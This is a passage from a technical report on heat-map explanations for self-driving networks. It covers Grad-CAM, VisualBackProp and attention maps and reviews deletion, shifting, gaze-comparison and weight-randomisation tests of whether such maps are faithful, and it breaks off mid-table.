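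Averaging the derivatives can hide features that control the steering, and reversing the sign doesn't prevent this. For example, a feature map might respond to lane lines in a network whose fully connected layers steer away from whichever line is too close. A stronger response on one side then turns the wheel toward the other. If the derivatives are +1 across the left half of the map and −1 across the right half, their average is 0. Grad-CAM therefore gives the feature map no weight, and the lane lines disappear from the heatmap even though they control the steering.

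A later variant, LayerCAM, avoids this cancellation by multiplying each cell by its own derivative wherever that derivative is positive. The left-hand line would reappear, and a second map with reversed signs would show the right-hand one. Grad-CAM++ gives cells unequal weights so that several objects of one class, such as a row of cones, all show up. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map in turn, runs the network again and uses the new score as that map's weight, so a layer with 128 feature maps needs 128 extra forward passes.

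### Coarse cells and the choice of layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. Their maps located objects less accurately the earlier the layer they used. But the last layer is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks they tested, and they suggest this is why their maps missed thin bicycles. In another photograph, the map marked two people's faces but not their clothes, perhaps because the faces were enough to identify them as people.

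Removing layers can make the grid finer. When Zhou and colleagues did this to GoogLeNet, its last grid grew from 7 by 7 cells to 14 by 14. The network's error in locating objects fell from 60.1% to 56.4%, but its error in classifying them rose from 31.9% to 35.0%. Carmakers are unlikely to accept a less accurate network to get a better heat map.

At the roadworks, a cell of 32 by 32 pixels could contain both a distant cone and the worker behind it. Enlarging the grid blends neighbouring cells into a smooth blob, which makes the map look more precise than it is. The grid is even coarser in one of the steering networks that NVIDIA used to test VisualBackProp. That network takes an image of 640 by 135 pixels, and its last convolutional layer is a single row of 17 cells. A Grad-CAM map from that layer would consist of 17 vertical stripes, each about 38 pixels wide, and could not separate a lane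 marking near the car from a lorry further up the same stripe.

Selvaraju and colleagues also offer a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. They showed 43 online workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers answered correctly 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. However, Grad-CAM only selects the region, and the fine detail inside it comes from guided backpropagation, which Nie and colleagues found hardly depends on the class.

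### VisualBackProp

Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, found another way to get a detailed map. The team, most of whom worked at the chipmaker NVIDIA, wanted to debug steering networks while they were running, so the map had to require less computation than a forward pass. It reuses feature maps that the network has already computed:

1. Take the feature maps of every convolutional layer after the ReLU.
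2. Average the feature maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid before it, using a fixed filter whose weights are all 1.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Enlarge the product and multiply it by the next grid, and continue in this way up to the size of the image. Then rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1.

In a single row of cells, for example, a deepest grid of (0, 2) is enlarged to (0, 0, 2, 2). Multiplying this by an earlier grid of (3, 1, 0, 4) gives (0, 0, 0, 8). The 3 might come from the edge of a tree, which the early layer responded to but the deep layer didn't, so it vanishes. Deep layers thus filter out irrelevant detail from the shallow layers, which supply the precise position.

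Bojarski and colleagues timed only two methods on a laptop graphics card. VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds on average to produce a map. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output value back through the network and divides it among the cells of each layer, took 24.6 milliseconds. A car at 130 km/h travels about 7 centimetres in the shorter time and 89 centimetres in the longer. Both methods are fast enough for a live display, so for an operator the choice between them depends more on what the maps mean.

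None of VisualBackProp's five steps uses a target score, whether the steering angle or any other output. Its averaging step, applied to the two feature maps in the table, gives 0.5 and 1.5 in the top row and 1 and 0.5 in the bottom row. The top-right cell is the brightest, though it held the strongest evidence against stopping and Grad-CAM left it dark.

The NVIDIA steering networks have three fully connected layers after the convolutions, and VisualBackProp uses none of them to compute its map. If an engineer reversed the signs of the weights and bias in the final layer, the car would steer left wherever it had steered right, but the map would be identical. A network that computes steering and braking from the same convolutional layers would have a single map for both. The map shows only which parts of the image produced activity all the way to the last convolutional layer, so an operator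 can't use it to learn why the car braked instead of changing lane.

Bojarski and colleagues give a mathematical justification for VisualBackProp. They treat the network as a system of paths from each pixel to the last convolutional layer and define a pixel's contribution as a sum over those paths. This definition includes the weight of every connection, but VisualBackProp omits the weights, so it can't distinguish connections that strengthen a response from those that suppress it. They argue that the error is small in practice when the filters are small. Even an exact calculation would give a pixel's contribution to the last convolutional layer, not to the steering angle.

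Their examples are nonetheless encouraging. They trained two networks on 190,000 frames of Udacity's driving video, using only the human driver's steering angle as the label. After training, the maps highlighted lane markings but not lines painted across the road. When the left-hand line disappeared between two consecutive frames, the highlighting moved to the right-hand line. In a sharp turn where one network's steering was wrong by about 21 degrees, the map highlighted a poor visual cue. But these are selected frames, and the team judged the maps by eye, partly by how similar they were to maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. NVIDIA later ran a stronger test on its steering network PilotNet, in which researchers shifted the highlighted pixels and measured the change in steering.

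### Recent driving systems

Two systems from 2025 present Grad-CAM maps as explanations of driving decisions, although in both the maps explain something else.

Ünal, Öksüz and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Interpreter*, applied Grad-CAM to an object detector in the driving simulator CARLA. They compared three versions of the detector and preferred the medium-sized one, whose predictions were correct 96.4% of the time. The largest reached 98.3% but was slower, and the smallest reached 87.1% and produced scattered maps. They say the maps show which regions affect the model's decisions, but these decisions are object detections, not steering or braking.

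A second part of the system, more closely tied to the driving itself, gives each nearby vehicle an importance score between 0 and 1, based on features such as its size, speed, heading and distance. The scores come from a model that learned to drive by imitating an expert, and the planner can use them. The system shows the scores as numbers on the vehicles, which adds information that plain highlighting boxes lack. Ünal and colleagues have tested the system only in simulation and report no trials with drivers.

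In *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (Mandalika, V and Nambiar, 2025), the maps are less closely connected to the system's decisions. The system detects objects with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, and lays Grad-CAM maps over the camera images so that human operators can "verify predictions in ambiguous scenarios". When Mandalika, V and Nambiar removed the camera images, detection accuracy remained 89.39%. They concluded that the images serve for verification and not for prediction.

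The heat maps therefore can't show what caused a detection. If the lidar produced a false obstacle and the car braked for it, a camera map might highlight a real pedestrian nearby, giving the operator a convincing but wrong explanation. The camera map could still be useful as a second opinion, as long as the display labels it as one. Mandalika and colleagues didn't test whether operators can verify anything with the maps.

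A map that highlights the right place also doesn't guarantee good driving. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian ones, where cars keep to the left. The study used integrated gradients instead of a class activation map and measured how much of the highlighting fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to its right.

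The network trained only on mirrored American images had 75% of its highlighting on the left, the side considered most relevant in Australia. It also steered worst, with a mean squared error of 930. The best network, trained first on mirrored images and then on Australian roads, had 53% on the left and an error of 3.5. An operator who had learned to look for highlighting on the left would have trusted the network that steered worst.

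### Transformers and vision-language models

Many recent driving networks use a transformer in addition to convolutions. The transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly updates every token with a weighted mixture of the others. Developers can display the weights, called attention weights, as a heat map with almost no extra work. According to the review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), the vast majority of methods that add explanations to planning and prediction rely on attention, even though such explanations are unreliable.

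The mixing is one reason for doubt, because after a few rounds the token at the cone's position also contains information about the lorry. A large weight on that token therefore doesn't show that the cone mattered. Yang and colleagues add that in planners with many components, internal attention may have little connection to places in the image.

Grad-CAM has the same problem, because it relies on each cell's value describing the corresponding part of the image. XPeng's network, described in *TuringPAI*, still begins with convolutions, which produce a grid with one cell for every 32 by 32 pixel patch. A transformer then mixes the cells and condenses them into summary tokens, about three for every ten cells, and only these tokens reach the language model. Grad-CAM could still map the convolutional grid, but maps from such an early stage locate objects poorly.

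The summary tokens can also draw on four successive frames. If a lorry has just hidden a cone, the cone may still influence the planned path, but a map of the newest frame can't show it. XPeng's team used integrated gradients, which trace the output back to the input and don't depend on a particular layer.

Yang and colleagues remove image regions instead of using the network's internals. They divide the images from six cameras into small regions, rank groups of neighbouring regions, and then rank the regions within each group. A single ranking covers all six cameras, so it can show that a planner relied mainly on, say, the rear camera. The search took about 3 minutes per sample for the fastest of three planners and 21 minutes for the slowest, which is far too long for an operator during a disengagement.

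The small additional networks in *Learning to Explain While Planning* are much faster because they run during the planner's normal forward pass, and they don't alter the planned path. But the operator sees an estimate of the gradients, which could be wrong in exactly the unusual scenes that cause disengagements.

These models also need a suitable target score, and *Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) offers one that could suit cars. It examines vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements, in navigation tasks that involve landmarks. For some of these models, the target is the planned waypoints multiplied by a frozen copy of themselves:

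s = Σⱼ yⱼ × ȳⱼ

Here yⱼ is a coordinate of the planned path and ȳⱼ is the same number treated as a constant. Unlike the distance between an original and an altered trajectory, this score generally has a usable gradient at the unaltered image. It could also solve Grad-CAM's problem with left turns. If the only output is a steering command of −0.225, the score is −0.225 × y, so a feature that pushes the car further left raises the score. The ReLU would then keep the evidence for the turn the car made. The map would still be blank for a car steering straight, where ȳ is 0, and in a long trajectory the largest coordinates would dominate the score.

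For each decision, the same paper records whether the movement was acceptable and whether the heat map was concentrated on the landmark. It then compares how often the map is on the landmark for acceptable and unacceptable movements. The difference between these two rates matters more to an operator than how sensible any single map looks. If the difference is close to zero, a bright patch on the landmark is no evidence that the machine is about to make an acceptable movement.

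## Experiments that alter the highlighted part of the image

Experimenters can test a heat map by checking whether altering the bright region changes the network's output more than altering the rest of the image, as it should. In the toy steering network, repainting the cone to match the asphalt changes the steering angle from 5.7 degrees to 0, while repainting an equally large patch of empty road leaves it at 5.7. A map that highlights the cone therefore passes the test, while one that highlights the empty road fails, even if it looks sensible.

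Experimenters often turn the check into a deletion test, covering the highest-scoring pixels first and recording the output after each step. Suppose a network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9. Following one map's ranking lowers the probability to 0.4 and then 0.2, while following another's lowers it only to 0.8 and then 0.6. The averages, including the starting 0.9, are 0.5 and about 0.77, so the first map ranked the important pixels higher. Papers usually report the area under the curve of output against pixels covered, where lower is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better.

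These tests make large changes to the image, whereas a plain gradient describes the effect of tiny ones. A gradient map can therefore be correct and still fail a deletion test. This would happen with the cone once the toy network's steering has reached its limit.

### Shifting the evidence in PilotNet's images

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, moved the highlighted pixels instead of covering them. Their network, NVIDIA's PilotNet, takes a single frame from a front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. The value is near zero on a straight road and grows as the turn tightens. They computed the maps with the VisualBackProp method, which multiplies averaged feature maps and never uses the steering output. The test had five steps:

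1. Mark every pixel whose map value exceeds a threshold.
2. Extend the marked region by 30 pixels. Cells in the deeper layers respond to large patches of the image, so the evidence may reach beyond the bright pixels. The team chose the figure of 30 by experiment.
3. Shift the marked region sideways, leave everything else in place, and record the new steering output.
4. As a control, shift everything else and leave the marked region in place.
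5. Shift the whole image, for comparison.

They repeated this for left and right shifts of different sizes and took the median change in steering over 200 images. Shifting the marked region changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

Shifting has an advantage over covering because a lane line that moves sideways still looks like a lane line. PilotNet's training images included simulated views from a car that had drifted off centre, so the network had learned how to respond to a road that appears shifted. However, shifting only part of the image still leaves unnatural seams.

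The 30-pixel extension makes the result less impressive. It turns a marked line 5 pixels wide into a band 65 pixels wide, and the team didn't report how much of the image the extended regions covered. If they covered most of the road, the "background" was largely sky and roadside, and almost any map that highlighted the road would have passed the test. A stricter control would have shifted an equally large region chosen without the network, for example by a simple edge detector.

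The test also treated all the highlighted objects in an image as one region. In one frame, the map highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, of a kind the team believed was absent from the training data. An operator at roadworks would want to know whether such a vehicle had influenced the steering. The test can't show this because it shifted the vehicle together with the lane lines, and its result was a median over 200 images, which may not hold for a given frame.

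### Masking attention regions one at a time

Kim and Canny (2017) tested highlighted regions separately in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They built an attention step into a steering network. The network divides the image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, gives each cell a weight, and multiplies the cell's features by that weight before estimating the steering. The weights add up to 1. The attention map displays these weights and is neither a gradient map nor a class activation map.

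A high weight doesn't mean that a cell affected the steering. Kim and Canny point out that the network has to attend to a bush in a place where road signs often stand before it can rule the bush out as irrelevant. They therefore added a program to filter the map. It scatters 500 random points over the image, more densely where attention is high, and groups neighbouring points into blobs. It then outlines each blob, sets the pixels inside to zero and runs the network again. The program keeps the blobs that make a difference and deletes the others from the map.

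They used more than 1.2 million video frames from about 16 hours of driving, mostly on highways in clear daytime weather, and left out frames where the car was stationary. They reported the share of deleted blobs for two of their three datasets. The steering errors in the table are average differences from the human driver's steering angle on test data, and the ranges cover three settings of the attention step.

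| Dataset | Frames | Blobs deleted | Error without attention | Error with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 522,434 | 62% | 2.54° | 2.44–2.56° |
| Hyundai research centre | 80,180 | 58% | 1.27° | 1.18–1.25° |
| Udacity | 650,690 | – | 4.12° | 4.15–4.19° |

Adding attention hardly changed the accuracy. The table doesn't measure the filter's effect, because the filter runs after the network has estimated the steering and changes only the map. The share of bright patches that the filter deleted matters more to an operator. Without the filter, more than half of the bright patches on the display would have marked things that, by this test, made no difference to the steering.

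The filter can still delete real causes. Suppose a car can keep its lane by following either the left or the right line. Masking one line changes nothing because the other is enough, so a program that tests blobs one at a time would delete both, even though the car would leave the lane if both were masked. The filter can also keep a blob that isn't a cause, because a black patch in the middle of the road is a strange object and the network may react to the patch itself.

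Kim and Canny also describe what counts as a difference in two ways, as an effect on the network's output and as a decrease in its prediction performance. In a disengagement, these could lead to opposite decisions. If a shadow pulled the car towards the cones, masking the shadow would make the steering more accurate. A filter based on any change in steering would keep the shadow on the map, but a filter based on worse performance would remove it, even though it caused the mistake.

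### Four explanations on three networks

Unlike the two experiments above, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) compared different kinds of map: Grad-CAM, plain gradient saliency, integrated gradients and object masking. It tested them on three driving networks, each of which receives two successive frames and predicts which of three actions are available: accelerating, steering left and steering right. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process each frame separately and then combine the results, while 3D-CNN processes both frames together. The dataset contained 500 two-frame clips.

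Object masking covers one detected object at a time, such as a car or a lane line, and measures how much the prediction changes. It then colours the object's box by the size of that change. The result looks like ordinary object highlighting, but it gives some information about what caused the driving network's output because the colours are based on the network's response.

For the deletion test, Zhang and colleagues covered a growing share of each image, starting with the pixels or objects that an explanation ranked highest. They compared the new predictions with the originals using the F1 score, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all predictions match. All the objects together covered at most 60% of an image, so the researchers calculated the area under the curve of F1 score against percentage covered from 1% to 60%. An explanation that never changed a prediction would score 59.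 The worst result in the table, 47.30, corresponds to an average F1 score of about 0.80, and the best, 30.94, to about 0.52.

Five licensed drivers also rated the heat maps from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness, with at least three of them rating each example.

| Explanation | LRCN-18: area | LRCN-18: rating | LRCN-50: area | LRCN-50: rating | 3D-CNN: area | 3D-CNN: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
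| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 3.25 | 47.30 | 2.91 | 38.64 | 3.20 |
| Plain saliency | 44.27 | 3.43 | 46.37 | 2.99 | 39.37 | 3.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 3.31 | 42.18 | 2.74 | 38.97 | 3.17 |
| Object masking | 30.94 | 4.20 | 40.01 | 3.52 | 33.41 | 3.82 |

Object masking had the lowest area and the highest rating on every network. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it is more faithful and more persuasive than the pixel maps. But the method ranks objects by how much masking them changes the prediction, and the test masks the top-ranked objects and measures the same change. They acknowledge that the method and the test "align well". A good score therefore shows that the ranking works for masking, which is how the method produced it.

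The same problem affects a newer comparison on planners that use six cameras. Yang and colleagues tested their region search on 1,000 samples against the masking methods RISE, which tries random masks, and EAGLE, which searches more exhaustively. On the planner BridgeAD, the deletion scores were 0.424 for RISE, 0.210 for their own search and 0.151 for EAGLE. All three used the same image regions and the same masking operation as the test. The comparison shows how much a better search improves the score, but it did not include gradient maps or class activation maps.

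Among the pixel maps in Zhang and colleagues' study, integrated gradients did best on LRCN-18 by a wide margin. On 3D-CNN, all three methods were within 0.73 points of each other, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead. An engineer therefore couldn't pick the best method for one driving network from results on another. The study had no random ranking as a baseline, so it can't show how much of any fall in agreement came from covering the right pixels rather than from covering any pixels.

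The ratings are a reason not to judge maps by appearance. Participants rated plain saliency highest of the three pixel maps on all three networks, yet it was the least faithful of them on LRCN-18 and 3D-CNN. On LRCN-50, integrated gradients was the most faithful pixel map and got the lowest rating. With five raters and gaps as small as 0.03 points, the order of the ratings could easily change in a larger study. The study also measured persuasiveness a second way, by having participants choose the available actions from only the highlighted parts of an image. On this measure, plain saliency came last on LRCN-18, where it had been the best-rated pixel map.

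### What masking does to an image

A network may fail on a masked image because the mask removed important evidence, or because the network has never seen masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these two causes in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their photo classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary images, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still contained most of the useful information, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

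In a deletion test, a grey rectangle covering part of the road might resemble an obstacle. If the network steers around it, the covered pixels count as important, even if they showed only asphalt.

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as a remedy. Their test covers the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains new networks on the result, and measures how far accuracy falls. Under this test, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, but two variants, one that squares the noisy maps before averaging and one that takes their variance, clearly beat the random ranking. These results come from photographs of objects, birds and food, but they give reason to doubt the good score of integrated gradients on LRCN-18. Integrated gradients often marks scattered pixels,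 and *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking isolated pixels lowers a network's performance by more than the lost information accounts for.

One drawback of retraining is that the test measures a different network from the one that drove the car, which is the one an operator wants explained. Another is that the holes left by masking can reveal the correct answer, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In their example, a network has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so masking leaves a hole on the correct side, and the retrained network can use the hole to answer correctly. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. The same could happen with cones on one side of a lane.

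Rong and colleagues fill the holes with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus some noise, so that a network can't easily detect their outline. This makes the results more consistent and avoids retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that this test and the retraining test both favour blurry maps, which could give class activation maps an advantage just because they are coarse. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) instead blanks out one random patch in half of the training images, so that a single network learns to handle missing patches and can be used to compare every method. A carmaker using this test would have to train its driving network that way from the start.

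The choice of fill can determine whether a test detects anything. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied the same maps to a transformer that classifies breast scans and changed only how they removed patches. With a black fill, Grad-CAM's deletion score was 0.347, barely better than the 0.355 of a random ranking (lower is better). When they excluded the patches from the transformer's attention calculation, without a fill, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random ranking 0.512. HiResCAM, another method, scored slightly worse than random with the black fill and clearly better than random with the patches excluded. Driving networks that use transformers would allow the same kind of removal. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) masks pixels, tokens and attention in separate tests of a driving network, and the method it proposes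 scores best in most of these settings.

Even a well-designed test usually rates a method by its average over many images, while an operator sees one map of one frame. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examined this gap using a small photo classifier. The study ranked several mapping methods on each image and checked whether the rankings agreed across images. The scores can be unreliable for individual maps and sensitive to details such as the replacement colour. Different scores meant to measure faithfulness also did not measure the same thing. A method that scores best on average may therefore produce a poor map for the frame in which the car disengaged.

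### Comparing maps with human gaze

Some researchers measure a heat map's plausibility by comparing it with where people look, without altering the image. *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents* (Karim, Li and Qin, 2022) applies this method to Grad-CAM maps of a network that predicts crashes from dashcam video. Twelve volunteers watched 100 five-second clips, half of which contained a crash, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The score is the average of the map's values at the places where people looked, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean, so 0 means no correspondence.

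Grad-CAM scored 1.23 on the crash clips and 0.50 on the normal ones, and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 1.13 and 0.86. Karim and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM gives a high-quality explanation of the network's decision. But they compared the maps only with people, who don't have access to the network's reasons. If the network had learned to predict crashes from the wet roads in its training videos, a faithful map would highlight the road surface and score badly, while an unfaithful map highlighting the nearest car would score well. An operator most needs the faithful map in such a case, because it would expose the fault.

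In *Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction*, Hwu, Levy and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with real drivers' gaze, using 56,266 dashcam frames recorded while people drove with eye-tracking glasses. They computed the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation for three versions of one network: with random weights, with weights learned from ordinary photographs, and with its last layers also trained to predict the car's steering and speed.

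By cosine similarity, which compares the values of two maps directly, the match with gaze improved with training, from 0.0091 to 0.0111 and then 0.0133. By rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pixels from dimmest to brightest, the version with random weights matched gaze better than either trained version. Hwu and colleagues suggest that rank correlation suits these maps poorly, because they consist of diffuse outlines while gaze is concentrated in a few spots. Even so, a network with random weights has learned nothing about driving, and its maps still resembled the drivers' gaze more closely on one reasonable measure. (Randomisation tests use such networks to examine the maps themselves.)

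Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured plausibility and faithfulness on the same driving images in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*. They recorded the gaze of people searching 320 road scenes for vehicles, with 49 participants for one half of the images and 27 for the other. They then computed maps for two object detectors with variants of Grad-CAM that keep the gradient's spatial detail. If plausible maps were also faithful, the maps closest to human gaze should have done best in the deletion and insertion tests.

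The relationship was weak or absent. In the insertion tests, the correlation between a map's similarity to gaze and its faithfulness was 0.09 for one detector and 0.18 for the other. Even at 0.18, similarity to gaze accounted for only about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. In the deletion tests, the correlations were −0.04 and −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

Used as if they were explanations, the gaze maps beat the computed maps in most of the insertion tests, even though the participants knew nothing about the detectors. Liu and colleagues infer that the detectors use much the same regions as people do, and that the existing maps fail to capture them. The shared task may also have helped, since both the participants and the detectors had to find vehicles, and any map that covers the vehicles should do well. Neither explanation extends to a braking decision, which may depend on only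 a few of the vehicles the network could detect.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the maps to look more like human gaze, using a method with only eight trainable parameters. The adjusted maps were more plausible for both the object detectors and two photo classifiers. They also scored better on most of the faithfulness tests for the detectors, but were usually slightly less faithful for the classifiers. A carmaker that tuned its display this way would have to test faithfulness separately on its own driving network, because the maps would look better to drivers whether or not they had become more faithful.

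## Experiments that scramble the network or degrade the image

Replacing a driving network's weights with random numbers leaves it unable to drive, so a heat map that explained its driving should change too. A map that still highlights the cones can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and some widely used methods failed it. Until then, researchers had often judged maps by their visual appeal. Many now run a version of this test on any new method.

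### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues worked with ordinary image classifiers, not driving networks. The largest was Inception v3, which they took already trained on ImageNet photographs. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The main test had four steps:

1. Compute a map from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again for the same image.
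3. Scramble the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain. Inception v3 took 17 rounds.
4. After each round, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They measured similarity in several ways. They calculated rank correlation twice, once from the magnitudes of the pixel values and once with their signs included. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of the edges in the two maps.

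| Map | Effect of scrambling the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, although its SSIM stays among the highest | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change at once, but the outline of the object remains | Depends on the measure |

A driver looking at a guided backpropagation map could therefore see crisp cones even if the network had learned nothing. This fits Nie and colleagues' proof about networks with random weights.

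In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but were no more accurate than chance on new ones. Plain gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. An equivalent test for a car would shuffle the steering angles among the training frames and check whether the maps still highlight the lane markings.

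Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance using a network with one 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a final sum. A pixel's gradient depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. Over plain asphalt, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the map is uniform. At the edge of a cone, some ReLUs switch on or off and the gradient changes, so even a random filter can produce a map that shows the cone's outline.

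### Objections to the randomisation test

The first objection came within months, in response to an earlier workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that integrated gradients had seemed insensitive because of how the team compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives them all zero, whatever the weights, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, close to what they got from multiplying the same image by two sets of random numbers. When they kept the signs, it fell to zero.

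Adebayo and colleagues included the signed comparison in their main paper and confirmed that the correlation disappears. But they maintained that a person could still mistake the map for a legitimate explanation. Sundararajan and Taly had largely conceded this, since people see the picture, not the numbers. A carmaker that uses integrated gradients would therefore be wise to show positive and negative values in different colours.

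The choice of images can also affect the result. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that when a digit is the only object in an image, even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. Similar maps from trained and random networks would then be weak evidence about the mapping method. They built images with a digit and sometimes an added shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Each was 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. It also highlighted the relevant half of paired photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon.

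Road scenes are more like these images than like a lone digit, because they contain many objects and only some affect the driving. However, Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks on the same image, so their result doesn't address the method's other weakness, that its maps hardly change with the target class.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction. Guided backpropagation did badly in the randomisation test, but in a masking test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs it clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They traced part of the discrepancy to the formula for SSIM:

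SSIM = [(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average values of the same patch in the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances, σ_AB is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 each and C₂ = 0.0009, the second factor is 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01. The maps therefore score as completely different, which counts as an excellent result, although neither contains any information. Gradient maps are often noisy, so this measure unfairly favors them.

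Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the later layers are randomized. If the early layers of a driving network ignore plain asphalt, scrambling the later layers can't make the output depend on it, so the asphalt should stay dark in the map. Strong responses also tend to survive the scrambling. By their formula, if one group of cells has values at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more once the next layer's weights are random.

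Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer in such a network, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The maps barely changed, which is the right result for a faithful method. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

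### Repaired tests and recent results

Two revised tests address these problems. The first, from *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad then did worse, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

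The second revision does without a similarity measure. It scrambles the whole network and calculates how much more disordered the map becomes:

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

The original map is e, the map from the random network is ê, and ξ is the entropy of a map's values, which is high when the values are spread evenly over their range. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the score is 0.5. A noisy map no longer guarantees a good score, because its entropy is already high and can rise only a little. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as random values, even when every weight in the network was random.

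Researchers still used the original test in 2026, often with these objections in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary check and reports that maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a photo classifier were randomized. By contrast, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested maps that resemble edge detection on 100 ImageNet photographs and found only 4% overlap between the regions selected before and after all the weights were scrambled. A map that looks like an outline drawing may therefore still depend on what the network learned.

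A high similarity score can also hide a change in the maps. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, one method's maps from before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that the method failed the test. But the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance. Operators look mainly at the bright spots, so the overlap is more useful for a driving display.

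According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), passing a network-scrambling test is necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task. Binder and colleagues' examples suggest that passing is not even necessary when much of the network's behaviour survives the scrambling.

### Randomisation tests on object detectors

Modular self-driving cars use object detectors, and Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the scrambling test on three such detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They computed maps for the class of each object and for the coordinates of its box. They scored the effect of scrambling on 15 everyday photographs, using a checklist that included whether the scrambled network's map still looked like edge detection and whether it highlighted only the object in question. A higher score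 means the map depended more on the network's weights.

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
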